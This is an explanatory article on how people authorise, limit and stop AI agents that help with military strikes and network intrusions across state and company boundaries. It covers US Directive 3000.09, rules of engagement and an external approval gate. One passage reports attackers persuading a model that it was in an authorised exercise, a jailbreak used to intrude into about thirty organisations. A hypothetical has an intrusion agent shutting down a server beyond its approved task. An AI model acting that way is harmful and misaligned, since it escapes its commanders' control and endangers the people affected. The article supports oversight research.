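# Human authorisation of AI agents that use force or coercion across organisational boundaries

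## What does it mean for a human to authorise an AI agent's use of coercion?

Human authorisation of AI agents in the use of force consists of the arrangements through which people permit, limit and stop AI systems that help carry out strikes, network intrusions and other coercive acts. An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out actions towards a goal with little step-by-step direction. A coercive act is one that harms or threatens to harm an unwilling party. Examples include bombing a missile depot, which is lethal, and breaking into a port's computer network and locking its cranes, which is intended to be non-lethal. Authorisation is a decision to allow a stated action within stated limits, made by a person with the authority to do so.

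Authorisation is harder when several organisations take part. An organisational boundary is where one state's, agency's or company's authority ends and another's begins. Foreign bombers using a host country's runway operate across such a boundary, and so does an intrusion tool that reaches the port through a server owned by a company in a third country. Different people can give approval on each side, and they may be approving different things.

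### One strike, four consents

Suppose an AI system proposes a strike on a missile depot. One state's satellites found the depot, and a second state's bomber will take off from a runway in a third state to strike it. The software that ranked this depot above the others runs on a private company's language model.

| Who consents | To what | When |
|---|---|---|
| State that owns the sensors | Passing on the data, perhaps with conditions on its use | Before the data leaves its hands |
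| State that hosts the base | Launching from its territory against an agreed kind of target | Days or weeks before a given flight |
| Company that supplies the model | The kinds of use its contract allows | When it signs or renews the contract |
| State that strikes | The campaign, the rules and the target | From the first political decision to the moment before release |

The case is a composite, but its parts resemble events from 2025 and 2026. In the American air campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026, commanders used Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines radar signals, drone and satellite images and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield. According to Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Maven also picks the unit best placed to hit a target and proposes the direction of attack and the munitions. Since late 2024 it has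 worked with Anthropic's model Claude, and together they can rank targets by importance, process damage reports after an attack and produce a new target list within minutes. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, is more cautious and attributes the account of Claude's use to press reports. Commanders still select the strike, so Maven as Klare describes it is closer to decision support than to a full agent.

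The British government first refused an American request to use its bases. On 1 March the prime minister agreed to let the US use them to destroy Iranian missiles in their depots and launchers, which Starmer (2026) called a "specific and limited defensive purpose" in *PM statement on Iran*. *The use of Fairford air base for US military strikes against Iran* (Drone Wars UK, 2026) dates the first bombing missions from RAF Fairford to 10 March. On 20 March ministers extended the permission to missile sites that Iran was using against ships in the Strait of Hormuz. These events do not establish that Maven chose targets for the Fairford bombers.

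The nearest counterpart to the sensor state's position is in the American campaign against suspected drug boats. According to Bertrand (2025), in *UK suspends some intelligence sharing with US over boat strike concerns*, Britain stopped sharing intelligence about such boats in the Caribbean because it believed the strikes were illegal and did not want to be complicit. Canada kept up its partnership with the US Coast Guard but told Washington that it did not want its intelligence used to target boats for deadly strikes, according to reports summarised in Just Security's *Early Edition* (2025). Withholding data takes effect at once, whereas a condition on its use depends on the recipient keeping its word and on somebody being able to trace one country's contribution after a program has merged it with many other feeds.

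The company's consent is the least familiar of the four. Anthropic refused to work on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. Klare reports that the US military barred it for that reason and recruited other suppliers, including OpenAI.

### The layers of approval

When a state carries out a strike, people at several levels approve it, each settling some questions and leaving others open. Digital Watch's *The human element in decisions about the use of force* (2020), which Merel Ekelhof and Giacomo Persi Paoli wrote for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, compares this process to an iceberg. The weapon in use is the visible tip, and people have made critical decisions well before it is used.

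Authorisation rests on a political mandate. A head of government or a cabinet decides whether to use force, against whom and for what purpose, and needs a legal basis for doing so. The armed forces then decide how to use that force.

Rules of engagement turn the mandate into orders about when, where, how and against whom military units may use force. How tight to make them is also a political choice. Drone Wars UK quotes the US Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, promising a war with "no stupid rules of engagement". Even tight rules only describe kinds of target and circumstance, so somebody still has to choose the specific target, such as a particular depot.

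In the operational plan, strategic commanders translate the political aim into military objectives, and operational commanders turn those objectives into tasks for particular units. When there is time, staff can study a target at length, which soldiers call deliberate targeting. Dynamic targeting takes much the same steps in less time, for targets found too late for deliberate targeting, and this moves decisions down the chain of command. In the 2003 Iraq war, bombers took off from Fairford without a target and joined a pool of aircraft over Iraq, and controllers called them in when they needed an attack. Drone Wars UK thinks it possible that crews in 2026 also took off without a target.

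Engagement authority is the power, held at a named level of command, to approve an attack on a given kind of target. Its holder has a narrower job than the planners and must judge whether a specific target falls within the rules at that time, given current information. The operator (a pilot, a drone crew, someone at a console) then carries out the order and must notice if the sensor shows something different from what the commander approved.

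After everyone has approved an attack, a human may still be able to abort it, but how long that remains possible depends on the weapon. A commander can recall a bomber for hours but cannot recall an unguided bomb once it has been dropped, and malicious code that has started copying itself may be impossible to stop within seconds. Most states in the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons agree, according to Digital Watch, that human control should mean more than the chance to abort an attack at the final moment. In coalitions, an officer may hold a "red card", which lets him keep his own country's aircraft out of an attack that breaks his country's rules. But Drone Wars UK judges it unlikely that any British officer could veto the use of an American aircraft on an American mission, even if it flew from Gloucestershire.

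An AI agent can operate at any of these layers. Maven is used mostly in planning and supplies the material for the engagement decision. We therefore learn little from the statement "a human authorised the strike" unless we know which human authorised it, at which layer, and how much the people and machines above had already decided.

### In the loop and on the loop

The simplest authorisation covers a single action, such as striking a particular depot tonight with specified munitions. If the system cannot act until a person gives that approval, there is a human in the loop. American officers had this role in the Iran campaign if they reviewed every target before a strike order, as Klare says they "supposedly" did. The White House counted more than 13,000 targets struck in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day. At that rate, a less laborious form of authorisation has obvious appeal.

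With a human on the loop, the system acts unless a supervising person stops it, rather than waiting for approval as it would with a human in the loop. If that person is overloaded, asleep or cut off by jamming, the strike goes ahead instead of being held.

A commander can also approve a class of actions in advance, such as strikes on all missile launchers in one valley until dawn. The commander may still require the system to get confirmation before each shot, or may watch it and be ready to stop it. If the commander does neither, the system is off the loop.

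The British permission of 1 March seems to approve a class of targets. A member of parliament asked the government whether it would assess each use of the bases for consistency with international law. In a written answer, *Iran* (Carns, 2026), the minister said that Britain considers permissions "on a case-by-case basis" and then described the agreement as covering missile facilities involved in strikes on regional allies. That describes a kind of target and leaves open whether anyone in London looks at each flight. Earlier, on 2 March, the Foreign Secretary was asked whether the government would approve targets, monitor each strike and suspend access if a strike hit something else. She referred to "longstanding operational arrangements for partners and allies". Human Rights Watch (2026) quoted her reply in a letter asking the Attorney General what those arrangements were.

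When a human approves a class of targets, the hard question becomes whether a given site belongs to that class, and whoever decides this holds much of the real authority. Chatham House's *UK arguments for US operations from its bases blur the line* (2026) doubts that anyone can determine in each instance which Iranian missile facilities have fired at Gulf states and which at Israel or American forces, let alone which will do so next. So the same strike could have a human in the loop on the US side, while the UK had only approved a description of permitted targets days earlier.

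Researchers disagree about whether approval in advance can be enough on its own. In *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020) explain that the surroundings trigger an autonomous weapon, so its user does not know or choose the specific target, time or place. They want a combination of controls: limits on targets, area and duration, measures to keep civilians out of the area, and supervision by someone able to intervene. Nathan Wood, of Hamburg University of Technology, is more permissive, arguing that limits set beforehand can preserve clear responsibility and control even for off-the-loop systems. In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, Amoroso and Tamburrini reject a single standard for all weapons. But because nobody can be sure how these systems will behave, they would impose the higher levels of human control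 by default and allow exceptions only where states have agreed on them internationally.

Much of this disagreement is about how well a target description written in advance will fit the situation when the agent acts. "Incoming missiles over open sea" will probably fit. Wood's case is much weaker for "facilities involved in launching strikes", which may not fit by then.

*Strengthening Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2026), a toolkit from the AutoPractices Project at the University of Southern Denmark, defines human agency as the capacity to understand and foresee what a system will do, to deliberate and decide in time, and to act in a way that affects its use. A supervisor "on the loop" who has a stop button but no time to think meets only the last part of this definition. The project's earlier survey of practices, *Governing AI Technologies in Military Systems from the Bottom Up* (Nadibaidze,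 2025), drew on 47 military, legal, technical and civil-society experts and warned against reducing human decisions to "a veto or nominal approval".

### Escalation that nobody chose

People want a human to authorise force partly to prevent unlawful killing and partly to prevent unintended escalation, which is a rise in the scale or intensity of a conflict that the responsible leaders did not choose. Leaders can also escalate deliberately, wisely or not. British ministers knowingly widened their country's part in the war when they added the Hormuz sites to the permitted targets.

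An accident is harm that nobody intended, and it need not change the level of the conflict. On 28 February an American missile hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed over 170 people, most of them children. According to the preliminary assessment that Klare cites, American intelligence maps did not show that the building, once part of a military base, had long been a school. It is unclear whether AI played any part. An accident in this sense can still be a crime or a scandal (Human Rights Watch calls the attack unlawful). It becomes unintended escalation only if it leads either side to fight harder or more widely than its leaders had chosen.

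Misreading could draw Britain into the war more directly. Britain permitted strikes that were meant to protect Gulf states, but Chatham House points out that Iran's authorities cannot tell those strikes from the rest of the American campaign. If Iran retaliates against a British base and Britain has to respond, Britain ends up deeper in a war that its government had tried to stay out of. British bases in Bahrain, Qatar and Cyprus were attacked, according to the House of Commons Library (2026), but this is poor evidence that the permission provoked Iran, because when Starmer announced it he was already describing an Iranian strike that had narrowly missed British personnel in Bahrain.

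In a hypothetical non-lethal version, an intelligence agency authorises an AI agent to copy files from an air-defence network. To stay hidden, the agent switches off a server. The agency does not know that this server also feeds the radar screens. The screens go blank, and the officers watching them conclude that an air raid has begun, although the agency approved only spying.

The definition has a weakness when several organisations share an operation, because "the responsible leaders" may disagree about what they chose. For example, a wider target list might be an escalation that the US government intended but the government that lent it a runway did not.

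### What the human is there to do

Jovana Davidovic, a researcher at the Peace Research Institute Oslo, thinks that most policies on military AI call for "meaningful human control" or "appropriate human judgment" without saying what the human is for. By the institute's own account, PRIO (2025), she asks policymakers to specify the purpose, type and target of human involvement. Purposes include safety, responsibility for the outcome, the dignity of the people under attack and trust in institutions. Some people add legality, arguing that the laws of war were written for humans to apply. The type may be direct control, deliberation, or just keeping the system to its commander's intent. The target is what the policy is meant to govern, such as the weapon, the software that proposes what to attack or the decision to fire.

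Human authorisation can serve accuracy, legality or accountability, and each purpose requires a different check. A hurried click, for example, can satisfy accountability on paper without improving accuracy. If the purpose is accuracy, the person belongs where testing shows that people catch errors the machine misses, and needs evidence that did not come from the machine. If testing showed that the person introduced more errors than they caught, accuracy would be a reason to take them out of the process. A check for legality needs someone who knows the law of war, has information about civilians nearby and can refuse. For accountability, it may be enough to have a named officer who knows how the system behaves and has agreed to answer for it, even if that officer is far removed from the decision to fire.

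Britain's main concern over Fairford was to avoid assisting an unlawful war or unlawful attacks. Reviewing the target list beforehand, or the record of strikes afterwards, would have suited that purpose better than controlling the release of each weapon. According to Drone Wars UK, the Ministry of Defence declined to tell journalists whether it could review either.

Davidovic (2026) argues in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain* that AI agents make the mismatch worse. She is concerned with agents built on large language models that merge battlefield data, decide which sensor to consult next, break a commander's goal into smaller goals and judge when to ask a human for help. As a minimum test, she proposes that human judgement must be part of the explanation of why this target was hit and not another. In her view, an officer who approves a strike using evidence an agent selected fails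 this test. She compares him to a prosecutor who charges an innocent man because the police left the man's alibi out of the file. The omission explains the wrongful charge much better than the prosecutor's signature does.

She considers the reply that developers exercised judgement when they built and tested the agent. She answers that an agent which rewrites its own sub-goals and draws on its own memory has moved too far from what the developers intended. She takes the idea of a human on the loop more seriously. But no person could follow so many steps in real time, so the supervisor would have to rely on another AI tool, and would be judging whether the agents were working properly, not whether the target was the right one.

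The prosecutor comparison supports a slightly weaker conclusion than Davidovic draws from it. Generals relied on evidence selected by their staff long before there were computers, and few people would say that they exercised no judgement. But when an agent selects the evidence, investigators have no counterpart to the police officer they could question about the missing alibi. Her argument is therefore strong where the purpose of human judgement is accountability. It is weaker where the purpose is accuracy, because she expects such agents to merge data better than older systems do, and a target list could become more accurate while the human role shrank. She also concedes that it is unclear how far armed forces have got with agents of this kind. She regards a ban as unrealistic and suggests a more modest remedy, in which policymakers would limit how far human judgement may be from the outcome,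 depending on why they wanted a human involved.

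## What do governments require of the human who authorises force?

The main American rule on autonomous weapons does not require a person to approve each attack, although American officials sometimes describe it as if it did. The rule, the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), is usually called Directive 3000.09. The Pentagon first issued it in 2012 and released the latest public text in January 2023. Its definitions are also used well beyond the Pentagon and featured in the department's dispute with Anthropic, as Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* points out.

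### Three classes of weapon

Under the directive, a weapon's class depends mainly on who selects the target.

| Class | What the human does | What the weapon does |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | Selects an individual target or a specific group of targets | May find, track and rank targets, time the shot and home in |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | Activates the weapon, watches it and can stop an attack | Selects and attacks targets unless the operator intervenes |
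| Autonomous | Activates the weapon | Selects and attacks targets with no further human action |

The Pentagon classes an operator-supervised weapon as a kind of autonomous weapon because it too can attack without an operator's approval. Just Security matches the semi-autonomous class to a human in the loop and the operator-supervised class to a human on the loop. The match is rough because a semi-autonomous weapon can finish its attack out of contact with its operator. Homing missiles that lock on to their target after launch still count as semi-autonomous if their crews follow procedures that make it likely that only the chosen target is in the seeker's view.

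Whether a weapon is autonomous depends largely on what counts as a target that a human has selected. An operator may choose a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of tanks, but a model of tank is too general to qualify. The British description of what American bombers could hit from Fairford (missile facilities involved in strikes on regional allies) also looks too general. If a munition rather than an officer had matched sites to that description, it would have been an autonomous weapon.

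Even a specific group of targets can break up before an attack reaches it. In an example from Just Security, a brigade launches a drone swarm at a tank formation that scouts saw twenty minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered to hide by the time the drones arrive. It is unclear whether the swarm may then hunt the tanks one by one, because the commander selected a formation that no longer exists.

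The class also depends on how a force intends to use the weapon. Anduril, an American arms company, makes Altius drones that can carry out a whole attack alone, but according to a 2023 interview with its chief executive, an operator still makes the final decision to strike. That use makes the drone semi-autonomous. A software setting or a standing order can therefore be the only difference between two classes, and a commander under pressure can change either much faster than an engineer can change the hardware.

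### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

Under the directive, designers must build every class of weapon so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The people who authorise or operate the weapons must also act with appropriate care and follow the law of war, safety rules and their rules of engagement. Neither duty requires anyone to look at each target, and the directive does not define "appropriate". According to Just Security, American diplomats explained in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level of judgement changes with the environment in which a weapon operates.

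Suppose the commander who approved strikes on missile launchers in one valley until dawn sends a munition to find them. At three in the morning it destroys one while nobody at headquarters is watching it. This can satisfy the directive, because the commander exercised judgement in choosing the valley, the hours, the kind of target and a suitable munition. The munition must stay within the time and area the commander intended. If it cannot, it must break off the attack or get further input from an operator. Testers should have tried it in realistic conditions, against an enemy trying to defeat it, before it was sent.

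In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a defence official claimed that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities. But the phrase "in the loop" does not appear in the directive's policy, review criteria or definitions, and the directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that can attack without further intervention by an operator.

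The official may have been describing practice. Just Security says there are no known reports that the United States has deployed an offensive, fully autonomous weapon, and it reads the directive as not currently authorising any. That reading is too strong if it means that the directive forbids them, because the text contains no ban and sets out a procedure for approving them.

### The senior review

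Most US autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before going into service. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve both times. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering at the first approval and the under secretary for acquisition at the second.

At the development stage, the officials mostly verify designs and plans. They check that the design allows for human judgement, accounts for risks to people and things that are not targets, and keeps failures rare and limited. Lawyers must have completed a preliminary review. By the later stage, somebody must have demonstrated that trained operators can use the weapon lawfully and with judgement, and that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it goes wrong. If its algorithms, targets, mission or surroundings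 later change enough to fall outside the original approval, the weapon needs a new review.

The three officials approve a weapon, perhaps years before anyone uses it, and none of them sees a target. They also work for the same department, so requiring them all to agree does not bring in an outside organisation.

Several kinds of weapon skip the review:

- semi-autonomous weapons
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, crewed platforms or uncrewed vehicles by attacking equipment such as an incoming missile
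- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment

The defensive exemption is easy to justify because attacks on a ship may come too fast or in too great a number for a person to approve each shot. The waiver is more worrying. It lets the deputy secretary of defense set aside the senior review for any weapon in cases of urgent military need, which are common in war.

It is hard to know how strict the review is. In DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023), Pentagon officials repeatedly declined to discuss which weapons had gone through it or would do so. Little had changed by June 2026, when DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) described the department as largely unforthcoming. Outsiders therefore cannot count the approvals and waivers, or tell whether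 any weapon has been refused.

### What the directive leaves out

The directive, including its requirement of "appropriate levels of human judgment", does not apply to autonomous cyberspace capabilities. An AI agent that breaks into a port's network and chooses which cranes to lock would need no senior review under it, whereas a missile that chose which crane to hit would. The directive does cover non-lethal and non-kinetic force when a weapon system applies it, so the difference is not that locking a crane is non-lethal. Other orders govern American cyber operations.

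The directive also excludes systems that are not weapon systems, which may include targeting software such as Maven. If Maven is part of a weapon system, it probably belongs to the semi-autonomous class, which includes systems that suggest and rank targets as long as an operator still selects them. In either case, it does not require the senior review. An officer who picks from a list that an AI agent compiled, using evidence that the agent chose, has "selected" the target for the Pentagon's purposes. Davidovic considers this kind of approval too thin to count as judgement.

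*Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes treating the software that merges sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. This would matter most for agents that decide what to strike. It would change little for software that only recommends targets, unless the Pentagon also narrowed what counts as semi-autonomous.

AI projects of all kinds come under a looser set of principles, which the Pentagon set out in a 2021 memo on "responsible AI". The Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, surveyed ten officials about ten such projects, some of which identify targets automatically. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes the findings, which were published on 14 October. Four officials said their project's requirements were not aligned with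 the principles, and three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system after deployment. Most had taken at least initial steps to follow the memo, some projects were at an early stage, and ten projects out of more than 300 are too few to give a reliable rate. These caveats do less to explain the staffing shortfall at the office that teaches the principles, which had authority to hire ten people in 2023 and had filled three of the posts by February 2026.

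### What changed in 2026

In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued on 5 June, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. The deadline passed on 3 September. No reliable public source shows that the Pentagon has issued the update, so the 2023 text remains the best guide to American policy.

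NSPM-11 suggests where US policy is heading. It calls for AI systems that respect the chain of command, and it keeps commanders and agency heads accountable for lawful use. It also directs agencies to make sure that no supplier can disable a system on which troops depend. It never uses the term "human judgment", and it mentions "human oversight" only to complain that America's competitors have little regard for it. The White House wants AI to be controllable, but defines this as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, which a human on the loop can do.

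According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, the memo makes the chain of command, rather than an external regulator, accountable for military AI. This rule is compatible with almost any degree of autonomy, because a named officer can be held accountable even for a weapon that picks its own targets.

Trump also rescinded the Biden White House's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (Memorandum 25) and its "associated guidance". The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) says the old memorandum burdened AI adoption with ideological mandates and made the forces dependent on single suppliers. Critics saw a loss of safeguards, including EPIC in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). The rescission leaves Directive 3000.09 in place. That directive predates Memorandum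 25, and Trump ordered the Pentagon to update it rather than cancel it.

American joint targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, foresees AI starting actions while humans monitor them. This describes a human on the loop, although an "action" may be well short of an attack, such as pointing a drone's camera at a new area. The doctrine does not override the directive, so a weapon that started an attack itself would still need the senior review unless it was exempt or had a waiver.

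The Pentagon is also reorganising the forces that would use such weapons. On 30 September, Secretary Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to build and supply autonomous systems for all the services, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities*. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, gives 1 October 2027 as the target for a first working version. A new combatant command needs legislation, and Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reports that support for it in this year's defence authorisation bill looks doubtful. If Congress does not act, the memo's writers expect the secretary to delegate authorities he already has.

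Hegseth wants the command to have "service-like authorities". Under the 2023 directive, the services design weapons that allow human judgement, and combatant commanders must use them as designed and approved. A command with both kinds of authority could be responsible for both designing and using its weapons, as Special Operations Command already is. The three officials in the senior review would then matter more, because few others outside the command would check its weapons.

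Congress could also require human judgement by law, and a secretary could not then change or waive that requirement unless the law allowed it. A Senate panel has approved provisions on human judgement for the fiscal year 2027 defence authorisation bill, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (July 2026). These provisions will bind the Pentagon only if both chambers agree on them and they become law, and the panel's vote is weak evidence that this will happen.

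### "Meaningful human control" and the official wordings

Many campaigners and governments prefer a different phrase, "meaningful human control", which the British campaign group Article 36 brought into the international debate in 2013. Its supporters want a minimum standard, under which an attack is unacceptable in any circumstances if people understand or influence it too little. "Appropriate" sets no such minimum, and for some tasks the appropriate level of judgement might be very low.

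Britain and NATO are closer to the American wording. In *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), the British Ministry of Defence called for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. It accepted that this could mean real-time supervision or limits people set beforehand. NATO's members agreed in 2021 to use AI with "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and with clear human responsibility, and to be able to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways. The phrase about judgement and care nearly matches one in the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, adopted in 2020.

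American, British and NATO officers could therefore all accept the munition that searched the valley until dawn. Supporters of meaningful human control would disagree about it. Wood might accept it, but Amoroso and Tamburrini would by default want more control. So the word "meaningful" does not settle much on its own. A government could make its requirements clear by specifying how large an area a weapon may search and for how long, what it may attack there, and when it must request authorisation again.

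### The review conference in Geneva

States discuss such limits under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular weapons and whose members decide by consensus. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, had wanted a binding agreement on autonomous weapons by the end of 2026. At a review conference in November 2026, states instead gave a group of government experts two years to develop an "instrument" on lethal autonomous weapons and recommend its legal status, according to the Turkish broadcaster A News. The instrument could become a binding protocol or something weaker.

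The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and stressed that a binding instrument was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that states had not agreed to start negotiating one immediately, as 163 of them had urged in a UN General Assembly committee. The Red Cross wants to ban autonomous weapons that behave unpredictably or directly target people, and to restrict the rest. Any member can block consensus, so Nakamitsu's optimism is justified only if states that have resisted a treaty for a decade change their minds within two years.

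The United States and Russia are among those that have resisted. Opponents argue that the law of war already forbids indiscriminate attacks with any weapon. They add that autonomy could make strikes more precise, and NSPM-11 makes a similar claim for AI in general. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* also notes the view that the United States may have to develop lethal autonomous weapons to keep up if its competitors do.

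The argument from existing law is incomplete because a ban on indiscriminate attacks leaves each state to decide how predictable a weapon must be before a commander may trust it. The Red Cross wants a treaty to settle this, among other points. The argument about precision is a good reason to permit some autonomous weapons, but a poor reason to permit unpredictable ones. The fear of competitors is harder to answer, because compliance would be difficult to verify. Inspectors will learn little from examining a drone if it can attack either with or without human permission.

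A binding protocol could still affect operations that cross borders. If Britain joined one and the United States did not, British ministers would have a new reason to ask which weapons were leaving Fairford and how they selected targets. But a protocol on lethal autonomous weapons may well leave out agents that break into networks and software that proposes targets to a human.

### Nuclear weapons

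Governments have promised more about nuclear weapons. On 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use them. This political statement did not define control or provide any means of verification. It also covered only the decision itself, so a president who ordered a launch within minutes because an AI system had mistaken a flock of birds for missiles would still have complied with it.

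In the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, Congress made it US policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards. These include the checks that confirm whether an order is genuine, and the principle that carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons requires positive human action. There is no penalty for ignoring this statement of policy, but a president cannot repeal it by memorandum.

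The framework that accompanied Memorandum 25 went further by prohibiting agencies from using AI to remove the human from actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. Including "informing" extended the human role to the warnings and assessments on which a president would rely. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review had contained the same commitment, but only as the policy of the Biden administration.

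NSPM-11 does not mention nuclear weapons. It rescinds Memorandum 25 and "associated guidance", which appears to include the framework and its prohibition. The 2025 act is still in force, and NSPM-11 does not withdraw the statement with Xi, but neither the act nor the statement clearly requires a human to check the warning before it reaches the president. Trump also ordered a classified annex to NSPM-11, so his administration may have restored that requirement in secret.

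## How can rules of engagement limit what an AI agent may do?

Government policies on autonomous weapons are too general for a computer to apply. Rules of engagement are more specific, and engineers can turn some of them into limits on what a machine can do. The rest depend on judgements that nobody knows how to reduce to a procedure.

Armed forces keep most of their current rules secret, but the general form is public. The International Institute of Humanitarian Law publishes a handbook on rules of engagement that any country or coalition can use. Suppose a navy stations an armed, uncrewed patrol boat beside a gas platform with forty workers, two nautical miles from the boundary with a neighbouring state's waters. An AI agent steers the boat and proposes what it should do. Its rules might include these:

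| Term | Rule for the patrol boat | Can software check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Area | Stay at least half a mile inside the boundary | Yes, if the boat knows its true position |
| Time | Patrol from Monday evening to Thursday morning | Yes |
| Target class | Fire only at armed boats | Yes, once something has identified the boat |
| No-strike list | Never fire at the ferry or at registered fishing boats | Yes, for vessels that are on the list and correctly identified |
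| Hostile intent | Fire only at a boat that is attacking or about to attack | No, although software can measure signs of it |
| Military necessity | Use force only if nothing milder will do | No |
| Proportionality | Do not cause excessive harm to civilians | Only in part |

### What software can check

Checking limits on area and time takes only simple arithmetic. The area check depends on an accurate position, though, so an enemy who sends an AI-controlled boat false satellite signals can lure it over the boundary without setting off an alarm.

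Target classes and no-strike lists are harder to apply because the agent must first identify what it has detected. Working out from radar and a camera that an object is a fishing boat is much harder than looking up "fishing boat" on a list. A list can also be out of date, as American intelligence maps apparently were when they did not show the school in Minab. Some rules of engagement repeat limits from the law of war. The *Operational Law Handbook* (2020), a manual for American military lawyers, gives the ban on destroying religious or cultural property as an example. Software can enforce that ban only at sites whose coordinates somebody has recorded.

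Hostile intent is roughly the intention to attack imminently. A program can measure a boat's speed and heading and register its failure to answer the radio, but a smuggler in a hurry or a fisherman with a broken radio may look the same as an attacker. A commander could order the agent to treat any boat within 500 metres and travelling faster than 30 knots as hostile. This would replace a judgement about intent with a rule of thumb, and the commander should be held responsible for any fishermen the agent wrongly treats as hostile.

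Someone judging military necessity has to compare force with the alternatives, including some the agent lacks, such as telephoning a neighbouring country's coastguard. Proportionality in the law of war means that expected harm to civilians must not be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Software can estimate how many people a munition is likely to kill, but there is no agreed unit for weighing those deaths against the advantage. A commander can set a ceiling on expected deaths and have software enforce it, though an attack below the ceiling may still be excessive if the target has little military value.

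Software can therefore safely block an action, but it should not be able to permit one on its own. Any shot from outside the permitted area breaks the rules, but a shot from inside it, during the permitted hours and at a permitted type of boat, may still be unlawful.

### Self-defence with nobody aboard

Rules of engagement usually allow self-defence. The American standing rules, in force since 2005 according to the *Operational Law Handbook*, treat self-defence separately from force used to accomplish a mission. Under American doctrine, a unit has an inherent right to defend itself against a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent, whatever its mission. A captain under orders not to attack anyone therefore does not need to ask permission to fire at a boat that is about to ram his ship.

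A self-defence exception makes sense for a crew, but it would greatly weaken the limits on a machine. If the agent may use force whenever it classes an approach as an attack, a finding of hostile intent overrides all the other limits, and hostile intent is among the terms that software handles worst. The rules are contested even for human forces. Corn argues in *Should the Best Offense Ever Be a Good Defense?* for recalibrating the standing rules on national, unit and individual self-defence.

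It is also unclear what force used to defend an uncrewed boat would protect. American doctrine refers to defending a "force element", including its personnel, and a lawyer could stretch that term to cover a boat with nobody aboard. The law of the sea does little to settle the question. Global ECCO's *Uncrewed and Autonomous Systems* reports that scholars disagree about whether an uncrewed platform is a "vessel", a word that the UN convention on the law of the sea does not define. Navigation rights depend partly on the answer. States already exploit such doubts. In December 2016 the Chinese navy seized an American uncrewed surveillance craft and, according to the U.S. Naval Institute, China's defence ministry argued that its navy had a duty to stop the craft from causing harm.

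A navy has reasons to defend its uncrewed boats, since they may carry secret codes or weapons and rivals will take more of them if they can do so without consequences. But these are much stronger reasons to retreat, wipe the codes or jam the attacker's radio than to kill three people in a speedboat.

If the speedboat is heading for the platform, forty lives are at stake, and the argument for force is much stronger. The navy could therefore give the agent specific permissions to protect people but no general right of self-defence. The American directive makes a similar distinction, since its exemption for weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles covers only attacks on equipment.

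### A gate between the agent and the weapon

Engineers could write the limits into the agent's instructions, but an attacker may be able to persuade the agent to ignore them. In November 2025 a leading AI developer disclosed an intrusion into roughly thirty organisations, in which state-linked attackers had convinced a model that it was taking part in an authorised defensive exercise. Burak Oktenli, who researches the governance of autonomous systems, discusses the case in an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point.

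Persuasion is one of three gaps he sees between a commander's authority and what a machine does. The second is slow review, because nobody has really authorised an action that the machine finishes before its supervisor can intervene. The third is that steps which are harmless individually can add up to harm, and a control that examines each step separately will pass them all.

His answer is to put the check outside the model, ideally anchored in hardware that the model does not control. Similar ideas exist in civilian research. Inverardi, Mirandola and colleagues describe a separate subsystem that enforces formalised social, legal and ethical requirements while an autonomous system is running. On the patrol boat, such a gate could work like this:

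1. The agent submits a proposed action in a fixed form that names the act, the target, the place and the time.
2. The gate compares the proposal with the limits that software can check, and blocks it if it breaks one.
3. The gate looks up who must approve. Moving a camera may need nobody, while firing at a crewed boat may need a senior commander.
4. If a person must approve, the gate sends the request and waits for a fixed period.
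5. The gate lets the boat act, hands the decision to a human, holds or aborts.

People misread orders, and an approval in the fixed form leaves them much less to interpret because it names one act, one target and an expiry time. A Russian fighter pilot fired at a British surveillance aircraft over the Black Sea after a ground station told him something like "you have the target", according to City AM's *Russia admits error after pilot ‘thought he had permission to shoot down’*. The pilot flying with him heard the same words, did not take them as permission and swore at him when he fired. Russia blamed a technical malfunction.

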